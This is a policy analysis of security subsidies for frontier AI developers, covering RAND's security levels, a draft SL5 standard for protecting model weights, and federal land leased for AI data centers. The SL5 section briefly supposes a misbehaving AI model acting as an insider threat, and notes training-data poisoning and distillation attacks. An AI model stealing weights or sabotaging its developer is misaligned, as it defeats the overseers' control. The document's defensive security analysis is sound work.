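# Federal Sites and Government-Hosted Secure Computing as a Security Subsidy for AI Developers

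## Background: stolen models and the kinds of public help

A security subsidy for AI developers is public help that reduces what a private company must spend to protect its most capable AI models from theft. A government can give money, or it can provide part of the protection itself by supplying land, buildings, guards, staff vetting or computing. Since 2025 the United States government has offered Department of Energy land to companies that build private AI data centers, and it has planned high-security data centers for defense and intelligence users. Either program could also serve as a security subsidy. The amount of protection a developer would get depends on whether the government supplies only the land, a protected building as well, or the whole computing operation.

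The companies concerned are the frontier developers, meaning those that train the most capable models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### Model weights

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns during training. They start out close to random, and the developer gradually adjusts them to improve the model's answers by running enormous quantities of text and other data through it. A frontier model's finished weights fill terabytes of storage, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

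Copying a model takes far less effort than training one. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those figures are now old; *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) puts the research and development behind a model's weights at billions of dollars. A rival reproducing a model honestly would need the computing power to train it, the training data and the methods. Besides the weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture (the layout the numbers fit into), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND priced running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that price, a million dollars buys at least 200 billion tokens.

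A developer that sells access over the internet can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it can do none of this with a stolen copy on someone else's machines. It also can't recall the copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

A model's abilities can be taken without stealing its weights. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, warned that six China-based firms had extracted capabilities from American models by distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). In distillation, a firm asks a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The questions can arrive through the developer's ordinary service, so a guarded building can't stop them. Research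 methods can leak too. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that these methods are held in code, documents and people's heads, and that a short conversation can give them away. Weights are easier to guard because they are large files, which a developer can keep in a few places and monitor.

### Attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways an attacker might get at model weights, from stolen passwords and bribed employees to armed break-ins. It then sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they could put into a single operation, and defined a security level to match each class. The levels run from SL1 to SL5, and each includes all the measures of the levels below it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions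 unchanged in 2026.

| Level | Attacker that the level should stop | Largest operation in that class |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; an insider has less money but real access |
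| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, with access built up over decades |

The step from SL4 to SL5 matters most for public policy. The leading cyber powers can each run more than a hundred SL4-class operations a year, while SL5 concerns the few targets that such a state wants most. RAND says that a system at SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers, but only that one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. SL5 is therefore a reasoned target that nobody has shown to work in practice.

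In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and that it would probably require help from the national security community. Gekker and colleagues estimate that a developer could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money, but that SL5 would take at least five years and active government support. These are expert judgments. Several of the experts work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to frontier developers, and they disclose that it could profit if governments took their advice.

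There is little public evidence of how secure developers are today. The Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, according to the Reuters account in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Reuters could not confirm the report. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk from the research organization FAR.AI, similarly guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that a few had perhaps begun on SL4. If these accounts are roughly right, the leading developers can hold off criminals but not a determined foreign intelligence service.

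Much of what separates SL3 from SL5, including the terminology, comes from the way governments protect their own secrets. A SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility) is a room or building that the US government has accredited for handling its most sensitive intelligence. Its builders follow ICD 705, a directive that covers the walls, alarms, entrances and soundproofing. TEMPEST refers to US standards against spying through the electromagnetic signals that electronic equipment gives off. The usual remedies include shielding the room and conditioning its power supply. A system with an air gap has no network connection to the outside world. This blocks ordinary remote hacking, but RAND's list of attacks includes ways to cross an air gap, since people and devices still go in and out.

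A security clearance is the government's decision, after a background investigation, that a person may access classified information up to a stated level. A company cannot issue one. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) substitutes vetting by the developer and leaves open whether this is good enough.

### Why a developer may underinvest

Every developer has a commercial reason to protect its weights. The case for a subsidy has two parts and rests on the claim that this reason is too weak.

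If a hostile state steals a model and uses it for cyberattacks or weapons research, the developer loses part of its lead over competitors, but much of the damage falls on other people. Gekker and colleagues add that each further layer of protection costs much more than the last, while a growing share of the benefit goes to society rather than to the company that pays.

To use invented figures, suppose a measure costs a developer $300 million and lowers the chance of a successful theft by ten percentage points. If a theft would cost the developer $2 billion, the measure is worth only $200 million to the company, so it has good reason not to buy it. If the same theft would cost the public another $5 billion, the measure is worth $700 million to the developer and the public combined. More generally, let *c* be the cost of the measure, *r* the reduction in the chance of theft, *D* the developer's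 loss and *P* the public's. The developer buys the measure when *rD* is greater than *c*, but the combined benefit exceeds the cost whenever *r*(*D* + *P*) is greater than *c*. The developer therefore underinvests when *c* falls between *rD* and *r*(*D* + *P*). In the example, a subsidy of slightly more than $100 million would change the developer's decision.

Strong protection can also put a developer at a competitive disadvantage, because it takes time as well as money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that measures against sophisticated attackers restrict collaboration and slow development, and that at the two highest levels they are likely to change how a whole organization works. RAND's SL5 benchmark, for example, would bar engineers from connecting an outside device to the isolated network even to repair a critical fault. A developer that accepts such rules falls much further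 behind its rivals if it does so alone than if they all accept them together. Money can pay for extra staff and equipment, but it does little to make up for months of lost progress.

Anthropic's safety policy gives some indication of how a developer handles this problem. From 2023, the company promised to adopt stricter safeguards, including safeguards against theft of the weights, if a model passed a certain level of capability, as its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes. The newer version makes recommendations for the whole industry, some of which used to be Anthropic's own commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company says it will work toward these recommendations but does not promise to carry them out alone. One would expect this from a company that worries about going first. However, the change covers safeguards in general and is not evidence that Anthropic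 spends less on protecting its weights.

The underinvestment argument is weakest at the lower security levels, where a developer's own losses already justify the expense. If Gekker and colleagues are right that private money can achieve SL4, the argument applies mainly to SL5. The size of the public's loss is also uncertain. RAND noted a continuing debate about whether and how much particular models need protection, and there is no point in guarding a developer's copies of a model once it has published the weights. Even if developers do underinvest, that alone does not show that a subsidy is the right remedy. A government could instead impose the same security requirements on every frontier developer, which would leave companies to pay for security but remove much of the disadvantage of investing in it first.

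### The ladder of public help

A government that decides to subsidize a developer's security can do so in two broad ways. A cash grant is public money that the developer spends on its own security, with or without conditions. An in-kind security subsidy is public help in the form of land, buildings, guards, vetting or computing. A developer can use a grant to hire guards and construct buildings, but it cannot buy some kinds of government help, such as security clearances or a state agency's counterintelligence work.

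The forms of help make up a ladder of five rungs, according to how much of the operation the government owns or runs.

| Form of help | Who owns the land | Who owns the building | Who owns the machines | Who guards them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Developer or its landlord | Developer or its landlord | Developer or its cloud provider | Private guards |
| Services at the developer's own site | Developer or its landlord | Developer or its landlord | Developer or its cloud provider | Private guards, with government advice, vetting or testing |
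| Leased land | Government | Private builder | Builder or its customers | The tenant, plus any government guards at the edge of the site |
| Protected building | Government | Government | Developer | Government |
| Government-hosted computing | Government | Government | Government, as owner or controller | Government |

The table shows the simplest version of each form, but real arrangements can mix them. For instance, a contractor might own a building that the government guards, or a tenant on federal land might also receive cash. Services on the second rung could include warnings based on classified intelligence and mock attacks by government hackers, who have tools that private testers lack.

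A higher rung means more government involvement, but not necessarily more security. RAND warns that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another, and only one of its nine categories of attack consists of physical intrusion. Leased land may bring a fence and some distance from the public road, but a fence does not stop an intruder who comes in over the network, and the lease does not change the software, passwords, suppliers or employees of the company that runs the data center. A protected building adds hardened walls, controlled entrances and perhaps TEMPEST shielding, but the developer's own staff still operate the machines inside. With government-hosted computing, the state can also decide who logs in, which programs run and whether there is any outside connection.

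Public help also has to cover every copy of the weights. RAND considers five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research, the developer's internal use, service to the public, and installation at a customer's site. If a developer trained a model in a protected building but served customers from an ordinary commercial data center, a thief would target the data center instead.

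## What a facility needs to withstand a leading state

The most detailed public design for protecting AI models against a leading state is the draft standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). About 100 engineers and specialists from AI developers, government and data center companies contribute to its technical work. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding they need it. IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also lists a roadmap and working prototypes among the task force's planned results.

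The document is version 0.1, a preliminary draft that the task force expects to revise considerably. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as construction and chip design, and adds them to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. A complete SL5 facility would also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. The acknowledgments name OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, but being named does not imply endorsement.

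No finished federal standard has the same scope. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for the standards agency NIST, covers only the computing environment and leaves the site, building, staff and supply chain to a parallel effort. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* examines where the assumptions behind general security standards fail in data centers that train frontier models.

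The SL5 draft assumes an attacker from RAND's top class, a state operation with about 1,000 experts, up to $1 billion, and knowledge years ahead of the public state of the art. The task force mainly has in mind a developer close to automating its own AI research, which may gain more from using a model internally than from selling it. The draft therefore describes a closed research facility with nothing on its protected network open to the public. It aims to protect research code and training data as well as weights, and to prevent sabotage as well as theft. It also treats a misbehaving AI model as a possible insider, but version 0.1 has no measures specific to that threat.

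### The network and the weight enclave

The protected network is air-gapped. It can extend over several buildings, including a remote office, as long as each one meets every SL5 requirement. Traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether even this would secure a long-distance link against a leading state.

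Inside the network, one or more weight enclaves hold the protected models. Every system that works directly on the weights must be in an enclave, whether it trains a model, runs it or analyzes its internal calculations. Researchers elsewhere on the network can query a model, but they can't read its weights. Each enclave must fit inside one facility, and no network link may directly connect two enclaves.

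Hardware at the enclave's boundary also limits how fast data can leave. If every other defense failed, a thief would still have to send a very large file over a slow connection. The weights of an illustrative model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, fill 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending them out would take about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second. At 1 megabit per second, it would take about 93 days of uninterrupted transfer, which gives the defenders much longer to notice.

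Sending *S* bytes at *R* bits per second takes 8*S*/*R* seconds. To make the transfer of this model take at least a year, an operator would have to limit the rate to about 250 kilobits per second. For a model ten times as large, a limit ten times as high would give the same protection.

Ordinary text needs little bandwidth by comparison. If a token takes four bytes (another illustrative figure), 1 megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens a second. The limit works only because the weights are much larger than the answers, and the draft calls for other controls where they are not. An operator can also save bandwidth by summarizing results inside the enclave, removing a model's intermediate reasoning before sending its answer, or moving data-heavy systems into the enclave.

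Section 3.9 of the draft contains this requirement but gives no number. Each organization is to set the limit based on the size of its models and the threat it faces, and an appendix lists the threshold as an open question. Two facilities could therefore both follow the draft and differ greatly in how long a theft would take. Guo and Tomlinson also mention rate-limited gateways as an option for some high-security data centers, but give no figure.

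Experts disagree about whether such a limit is worthwhile. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought it would be extremely useful and hardly disrupt legitimate work, while others thought it would be ineffective and severely harm that work. The limit also does not protect research methods, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some of these fit into a few lines of code.

### The building

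All hardware on the protected network sits in what the draft calls red zones, which follow the construction rules for SCIFs in ICD 705. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier with soundproofing. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them, and openings for pipes and cables must not weaken the barrier. Red zones also need the TEMPEST measures, shielding and power conditioning. Every entrance is a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that lets in one authorized person at a time.

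Racks that process protected weights need a second layer of shielding that weakens signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power, over a wide range of frequencies. Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether every such rack needs the full specification, or whether an enclave should be a separate rack, room or building.

Sensors cover the entrances and detect movement inside. Someone must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material is kept outside approved containers (open storage), or within 15 minutes if staff lock it in approved containers when nobody is there (closed storage). Racks of running servers look more like open storage, but the draft doesn't specify which limit applies, who must respond, or whether responders must carry weapons.

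Under the draft, the developer's chief security officer or site manager, rather than the government, accredits the building. The task force asks whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance. It also suggests that ICD 705 may need an update for AI data centers, which house far more power and cooling equipment than an ordinary secure office.

### The machines

AI accelerators are specialized chips that do most of the calculation in training and running a model. They work inside a host computer, whose main processor and operating system normally have extensive control over them. The draft requires an accelerator to be able to block the host's access to its memory. The weights arrive encrypted, and the chip decrypts them only after blocking that access. It then encrypts the results before restoring access, so an intruder who controlled the host would see encrypted data.

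Accelerators must also resist physical tampering and encrypt whatever they send to each other. Before a chip receives sensitive data, it must prove cryptographically its identity and what firmware it is running, a step known as attestation. Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls a device. Guo and Tomlinson count attacks on it among the most significant threats to AI data centers because malicious firmware can survive reinstallation of the operating system. The draft's remedy is to accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed.

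Every program on an enclave's accelerators must also carry a cryptographic signature showing that an approved party released exactly that code, and the chip runs only code with a valid signature. Permitted operations might still leak data in combination, so the draft also requires a check on the order in which they run or on their combined effect.

Confidential computing already provides some of this. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe it as hardware isolation of the processor and memory, with cryptographic proof of which workload is running. The experts RAND consulted in 2024 overwhelmingly agreed that it was the next strategic step, although it was not yet ready for production. In a ranking by Gekker and colleagues, more than 20 specialists put it fourth among all AI security priorities and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth.

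Current chips do not meet the draft's requirements. In Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area of the host's main processor, but the draft calls for the accelerator itself to control them. The security claims for commercial accelerators also exclude physical attacks. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, says today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against an attacker who measures its power use or electromagnetic emissions. It also says that secret chip designs make this hard for outside researchers to check.

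Newer products may close part of the gap. VentureBeat has reported that Nvidia's Rubin generation, the successor to Blackwell, supports encryption across a whole rack. That would help protect traffic between chips, but tamper resistance and control over memory are separate requirements. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, shows that an accelerator can protect a model without trusting the main processor. Turning such a design into a commercial product takes years, because the manufacturer has to include the features before sending the final chip design to the factory. Another of the task force's open questions is whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

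### The people

Spies and bribed employees can get past much of this, and governments usually guard against them with security clearances. The draft replaces clearances with five private sensitivity levels. At every level, the employee fills in a disclosure form modeled on the SF-86, the questionnaire for US clearances, and the employer checks it against sources a company can lawfully use. For the top two levels, the employer also interviews the employee and people who know them. The employer repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Employees with more access must also accept more intrusive requirements, such as reporting foreign contacts, giving notice of travel and limiting which jobs they take later.

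Only staff at the highest level may enter a red zone without an escort, and at least two authorized people must be present at all times. Two people must also approve any sensitive operation on the weights or their encryption keys, and for operations on the weights, at least one of them must be at the highest level. The draft relies heavily on these rules because a second person provides some protection if vetting has missed a spy.

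RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Privacy law may also hinder close monitoring, particularly in California and Illinois. The task force has not yet decided how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard.

### Suppliers and incoming data

The remaining layer protects against components altered before delivery. Developers must keep an inventory of suppliers ranked by importance, extend their security terms to subcontractors, and test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. They must also inspect critical hardware, for example with X-rays. Where the market allows, they should buy from more than one source. This may be difficult. Guo and Tomlinson describe the supply chain for AI hardware as concentrated and poorly secured, and IAPS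 notes that data centers depend on some components made in China.

Attackers may also plant text or images in training data to corrupt a model. New data must stay in an area physically separate from the internal systems until automated tools have screened it, and people review at least a sample of what the tools flag. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detection is not good enough against a sophisticated attacker. The draft requires developers to invest in better methods, but nobody knows whether research will produce them.

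### What money can buy

A developer with enough money could already order much of what the draft requires. Other parts exist only as designs or take years to build, and a few depend on the government. The table sorts the requirements into these groups and adds government help that the draft or its supporters describe as useful.

| Layer | Money buys it now | Money buys it only after years of lead time | Only a government can supply or authorize it |
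|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Air gap, paired commercial encryptors, outbound rate limits, encrypted storage media, alarmed cable conduits | Ways to train one model across separate enclaves | NSA-certified "Type 1" encryptors |
| Building | Mantraps, alarms, shielded racks, private guards | A complete shell to ICD 705 and TEMPEST specifications | Official accreditation, police or military response |
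| Machines | Code testing and signing, the confidential computing in current chips | Accelerators that control their own memory, resist tampering and check combinations of operations | Anti-tamper technology that the government has withheld |
| People | Private background checks, monitoring, escorts, two-person rules | A sufficiently large staff with the highest level of vetting | Security clearances, classified threat intelligence |
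| Suppliers and data | Inventories, inspections, contract terms, quarantine of new data | Alternative suppliers, reliable detection of hostile data | Access to the Trusted Foundry program for secure chips |

The building belongs in the middle column because construction takes time and shielding is hard to add later. IAPS likewise says of AI data centers in general that security is simpler and cheaper to include at the start, and sometimes can't be added later. Reliable detection of hostile data is a less certain entry because money and time may not be enough to achieve it.

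The draft requires almost nothing in the right-hand column, because the task force wrote it for private companies and used private substitutes wherever it could. Government contractors can already obtain Type 1 encryptors and use the Trusted Foundry program, so a contract may be enough for those items. The private substitutes for clearances, threat intelligence and armed response vary widely in quality.

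The substitute looks weakest on vetting. Thiergart and colleagues call their system the "strongest feasible private-sector approximation" of government clearances, but they also describe private vetting as inherently limited. A company can't search intelligence files for a job applicant's foreign contacts. If private vetting proves insufficient, the task force sees three ways the government might help: classified contracts, information sharing and new legal authority. None of these requires the government to own the data center. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, likewise proposes that federal agencies develop a screening process for AI staff, citing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent.

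Better vetting would reduce the danger from insiders but not remove it. IAPS notes that foreign actors frequently breach even high-security government systems, so a facility would still need the two-person rules even if everyone there held a clearance.

Classified threat intelligence has no real private equivalent. Companies can share what they observe on their own networks, and security firms sell reports on known hacking groups, but only a government can pass on what it has learned about a planned operation from its spies and intercepts. Gekker and colleagues include such sharing among the needs that go beyond any one company. The government could also provide this help at a developer's own premises. IFP suggests faster clearances for key employees so that they can receive the intelligence, and quarterly mock attacks by the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command.

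A developer can hire armed guards and station them close enough to arrive within five minutes, but it can't give them police powers, and they would be little use against a military attack. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centers in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. The strikes interrupted power, and the fire suppression systems caused further water damage. ICD 705 walls and alarms are meant for intruders and eavesdroppers, so protection against drones or missiles would have to come from the armed forces. Such protection matters more for a site an enemy can easily reach than for one in the middle of the United States, and more for keeping a model available than for keeping it secret.

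### The cost to research

Researchers often work with a model by writing a few lines of code, looking at the result and changing the code. The draft bans interactive coding environments inside a weight enclave and requires every program to be tested and signed before it runs. A researcher who would normally adjust an analysis twenty times in an afternoon would have to put each new version through that process.

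The restriction applies only inside the enclave. On the wider protected network, researchers can run experimental code that has not had a full human review, provided that they confine it to an isolated environment. The task force expects AI models to run their own experiments there too. Work that needs only a model's answers could therefore continue fairly quickly. Training, fine-tuning and the study of a model's internal workings would slow down the most because they need direct access to the weights.

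The rules would also limit the size of a training run. Developers increasingly combine data centers in different places when one site cannot supply enough power. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft, which links distant sites with dedicated fiber-optic cables so they can train a model together almost in real time. Weight enclaves cannot do this. Sites training one model must regularly exchange the weight changes each has calculated, and in a simple scheme one full set of changes can be as large as the weights themselves. For the illustrative trillion-parameter model, that would again be 1 terabyte, which would take about 93 days to send at 1 megabit per second.

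Transfers above the limit must travel on encrypted storage media. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that staff could carry the changes between sites once a day during reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model improves through trial and error). They acknowledge that training across several sites may not be feasible under these rules. A developer might then have to fit its largest run into a single protected facility, which would need a correspondingly large power supply.

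Maintenance would also take longer. Guo and Tomlinson note that hardware in very large AI data centers fails every day and sometimes every hour. Under the draft, a technician without the highest level of vetting needs an escort throughout the repair, and staff must log everything the technician does. The ban on wireless devices, cameras and microphones also rules out an ordinary video call from inside a red zone to a colleague or supplier.

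Among the measures RAND considered for SL4 and SL5, experts disagreed most about those that would significantly harm productivity, collaboration and workplace culture. They disputed how great the harm would be and whether the measures were necessary. No one appears to have measured how much SL5 rules slow a research team. Current practice is some way short of those rules, since the speaker in *Security* noted that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

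These objections carry less weight for a finished model that will only answer questions. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 design for this use, with strict partitions between systems and data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. RAND's researchers believe it can be built now with proven technology. This is consistent with RAND's 2024 judgment that SL5 was out of reach, because the new design does less, with fixed software, few connections and restricted access. The researchers recommend it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but it is still a proposal, and they call for detailed design work and prototypes. IFP also wants to begin with small pilot facilities that run models but do not train them from scratch.

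### The cost in money

There appears to be no published, itemized estimate of the cost of SL4 or SL5. The draft standard contains no prices. RAND indicates the cost only indirectly, by calling for eight independent layers of security in its SL5 benchmark, compared with four at SL4. IFP comes closest to giving a figure, expecting full-scale SL5 facilities to require "tens of billions in funding", but it gives no breakdown. A large AI data center is already extremely expensive without special protection, so the figure doesn't show how much would go to security.

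Delay could be one of the larger expenses. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a year late would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime, or over 5 percent of its total value. The estimate concerns ordinary delays, such as waiting for permits or a connection to the power grid. But a developer that had to wait a year for shielded construction or suitable chips would lose income in much the same way, in addition to paying for the walls, guards and equipment.

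## Department of Energy land for private AI data centers

The Department of Energy owns large tracts of land around its laboratories, nuclear weapons plants and former uranium enrichment plants. In April 2025 it began looking for private companies to build AI data centers there. By the end of 2026, one frontier developer, OpenAI, had agreed to use a campus that lies partly on this land, but no data center in the program was running.

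### From 16 possible sites to four

The department started by issuing a nonbinding request for information to industry on 3 April 2025. The request listed 16 possible sites, including research laboratories such as Argonne, near Chicago, and Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles nuclear weapons. The department hoped that data centers would be operating by the end of 2027.

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14318 to speed up federal permits for data centers. It applies to large projects, such as an AI data center that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power and has at least $500 million committed to it. Trump directed federal agencies to shorten environmental reviews and to help developers reuse contaminated land. He also told the Departments of Energy and the Interior to offer sites, the military to lease land on its bases, and the Department of Commerce to arrange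 financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. The order revoked President Biden's EO 14141 of January 2025, which had attached security conditions to federal sites.

The next day the Department of Energy chose four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Portsmouth, a former enrichment plant in southern Ohio, was on the April list but was not chosen, though it has since become the largest project.

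The department opened formal competitions that autumn. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, asked for proposals for Savannah River in September, according to MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project*. The department invited proposals for Oak Ridge in October and Paducah in November, and also sought developers for the Idaho site.

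### The sites at the end of 2026

| Site | Private developer | Planned size | AI company named as user | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy | About 10 gigawatts | OpenAI | Groundbreaking in March 2026; federal lease still unsigned in late August |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield for the data centers, NextEra for the power | 1.8 gigawatts | None | Partnership announced in July 2026; federal lease still unsigned in late August |
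| Savannah River, South Carolina | A consortium led by Amentum | 1 gigawatt | None | Lease negotiations since July 2026 |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | Two parcels, 245 acres together | None | Proposals turned down for now |
| Idaho | None announced | Not announced | None | No public sign of a selection |

**Portsmouth.** SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank, announced in March 2026 that it would build a 10-gigawatt campus at the former enrichment plant (Forster, 2026, *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*). One gigawatt is roughly the output of a nuclear power plant. In August OpenAI said it would lease about 8 gigawatts of the campus for 20 years. It expects the first 800 megawatts to be ready in 2028 and construction to continue until 2032.

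Reports differ on the size of OpenAI's data center lease in Ohio. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio* describes a 10-gigawatt deal, while The Straits Times' *OpenAI to lease massive new AI data centre in US* (2026) gives 4.25 gigawatts at first, with a possible 3.75 more, for a total of 8. The two reports are probably measuring different things, since Plant Services' *Nvidia secures AI compute capacity at data center campus in Ohio* counts the 8 gigawatts as capacity for computing equipment, and a campus also needs power for cooling.

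It is uncertain how much of the campus will stand on government land. The Straits Times places it on the site of the old plant, but Plant Services describes a development across private and federal land. Forster cites SB Energy's permit applications to Ohio's environmental agency, which identify a little over 1,000 acres of private land for several data centers and their power plants. SB Energy had secured options to buy those parcels and planned to start construction in October. The plant site is still undergoing an extensive cleanup of radioactive and other contamination. OpenAI's first buildings may therefore stand next to the federal site rather than on it.

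The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes a planned data center campus at Paducah, another former enrichment plant. Brookfield, an investment firm, will develop and operate the campus. NextEra, an energy company, will build and own 2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of battery storage. The department puts the private investment at more than $100 billion and expects construction to finish in 2031. *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky* (Tamborrino, 2026) gives the completion year as 2032 and reports that about 1.2 of the 1.8 gigawatts of utility capacity will be computing capacity. The department's announcement names no AI company as a user.

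In July 2026 the NNSA chose Amentum, a government contractor, to negotiate a lease in phases for land at Savannah River. Amentum's group proposes a 1-gigawatt data center with about 2 gigawatts of its own generation, starting with natural gas and moving to nuclear power. MeriTalk notes that this was not a lease award. The parties still have to agree on terms, obtain permits and pass safety and security reviews. DC BLOX, the data center company in the group, named no AI developer when it announced its role. In December, *Savannah River draws water-thirsty AI data centers on GA-SC border* (Van Brimmer, 2026) still described the site only as a future home for data centers.

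The department offered 95 acres near Oak Ridge National Laboratory and 150 acres at the East Tennessee Technology Park, where the K-25 plant once enriched uranium for atomic bombs. Companies submitted proposals by the 1 December 2025 deadline. According to Pounds in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, a spokesman said in August 2026 that the department was turning them down for now to concentrate on Portsmouth and Paducah. He gave no other reason and did not rule out data centers at Oak Ridge later.

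The Department of Energy does not appear to have announced a developer for its Idaho data center site. In December 2026 it left Idaho off a list of three possible host states for a new nuclear campus (Erblat and Merzbach, 2026, *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus*), but that is a separate competition and does not settle what will happen to the data center site.

The armed forces have a similar program on military bases. The Army has asked for proposals at nine installations, including Fort Bragg in North Carolina and Fort Hood in Texas, according to TechRadar's *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*. Companies may propose a power plant alone, but any data center must include one. Companies must be able to restore power within one hour of a grid failure and keep it running for 14 days. The land may also need a lot of work. For example, the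 358 acres on offer at Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky have a transmission line but no water distribution system.

### How the leases work

Putting an AI company's data center on federal land can involve two contracts. The government leases the land to a developer under a ground lease, and the developer builds the data center and leases it to the AI company. OpenAI's 20-year agreement for data centers is with SB Energy. When OpenAI announced it, the Department of Energy had not yet completed and signed its leases for Portsmouth and Paducah.

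The department has two main legal powers to lease land. The Atomic Energy Act gives it a broad power. Section 646 of the Department of Energy Organization Act is more detailed and covers property that the department does not currently need at facilities it is closing or reconfiguring, which describes the old enrichment plants. A lease under section 646 can last up to ten years, with an option to renew for longer if the Secretary of Energy finds that this promotes national security or the public interest. A developer whose tenant had signed for 20 years would need that option. Before signing, the department must also get environmental regulators to agree that the terms are safe, given the condition of the land.

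Section 646 allows the department to charge less than the market rent. It can also accept services in place of money, including protection and maintenance of the leased property, so a tenant could pay part of its rent by guarding the site. By contrast, the law on leasing military land requires payment, in cash or in kind, worth at least the market value of the lease. The department's Paducah announcement gives neither the rent nor the legal authority for the lease, so the size of any discount is unknown.

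Private companies pay for construction and power. At Portsmouth, SB Energy has announced $33 billion for more than 9 gigawatts of gas-fired generation and over $4 billion for transmission lines. OpenAI says other electricity customers will not pay any of the cost of upgrading the grid. The White House has asked the industry for the same assurance in its Ratepayer Protection Pledge, but Tamborrino describes the pledge as nonbinding.

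Nvidia is supporting the financing at Portsmouth. If OpenAI left, SB Energy would first look for another tenant at the same price and then try to sell the site. Nvidia would cover any shortfall from an agreed value, up to $105 billion once the first phase is complete, according to Hindustan Times. The guarantee makes it easier for SB Energy to borrow. It also means the user of a building on federal land could change during the lease, so a security arrangement made with OpenAI would not automatically bind its successor.

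The developers own what they build. SB Energy will own and operate the Ohio data centers. At Paducah, Brookfield will operate the campus and NextEra will own the power equipment. This puts the program at the leased-land level of public help. Government-owned computers at the national laboratories belong to different programs.

### What the tenant gains and the public gives up

A discount on the rent would probably be small next to the cost of a data center. The yearly subsidy is the value of the land times the normal yearly return on land, minus the yearly rent the tenant pays. If a tenant paid no rent on 1,000 acres, at a hypothetical price of $20,000 an acre and a 5 percent return, the subsidy would be $1 million a year. At ten times that price, it would be $10 million a year, or 0.01 percent of the cost of a $100 billion project.

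Opening sooner could be worth much more. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a one-year delay costs over $500 million for a 100-megawatt data center. If the loss grew in proportion to size, it would be about $6 billion for Paducah's 1.2 gigawatts of computing. A federal site would be a substantial subsidy if it let a developer open even a few months earlier.

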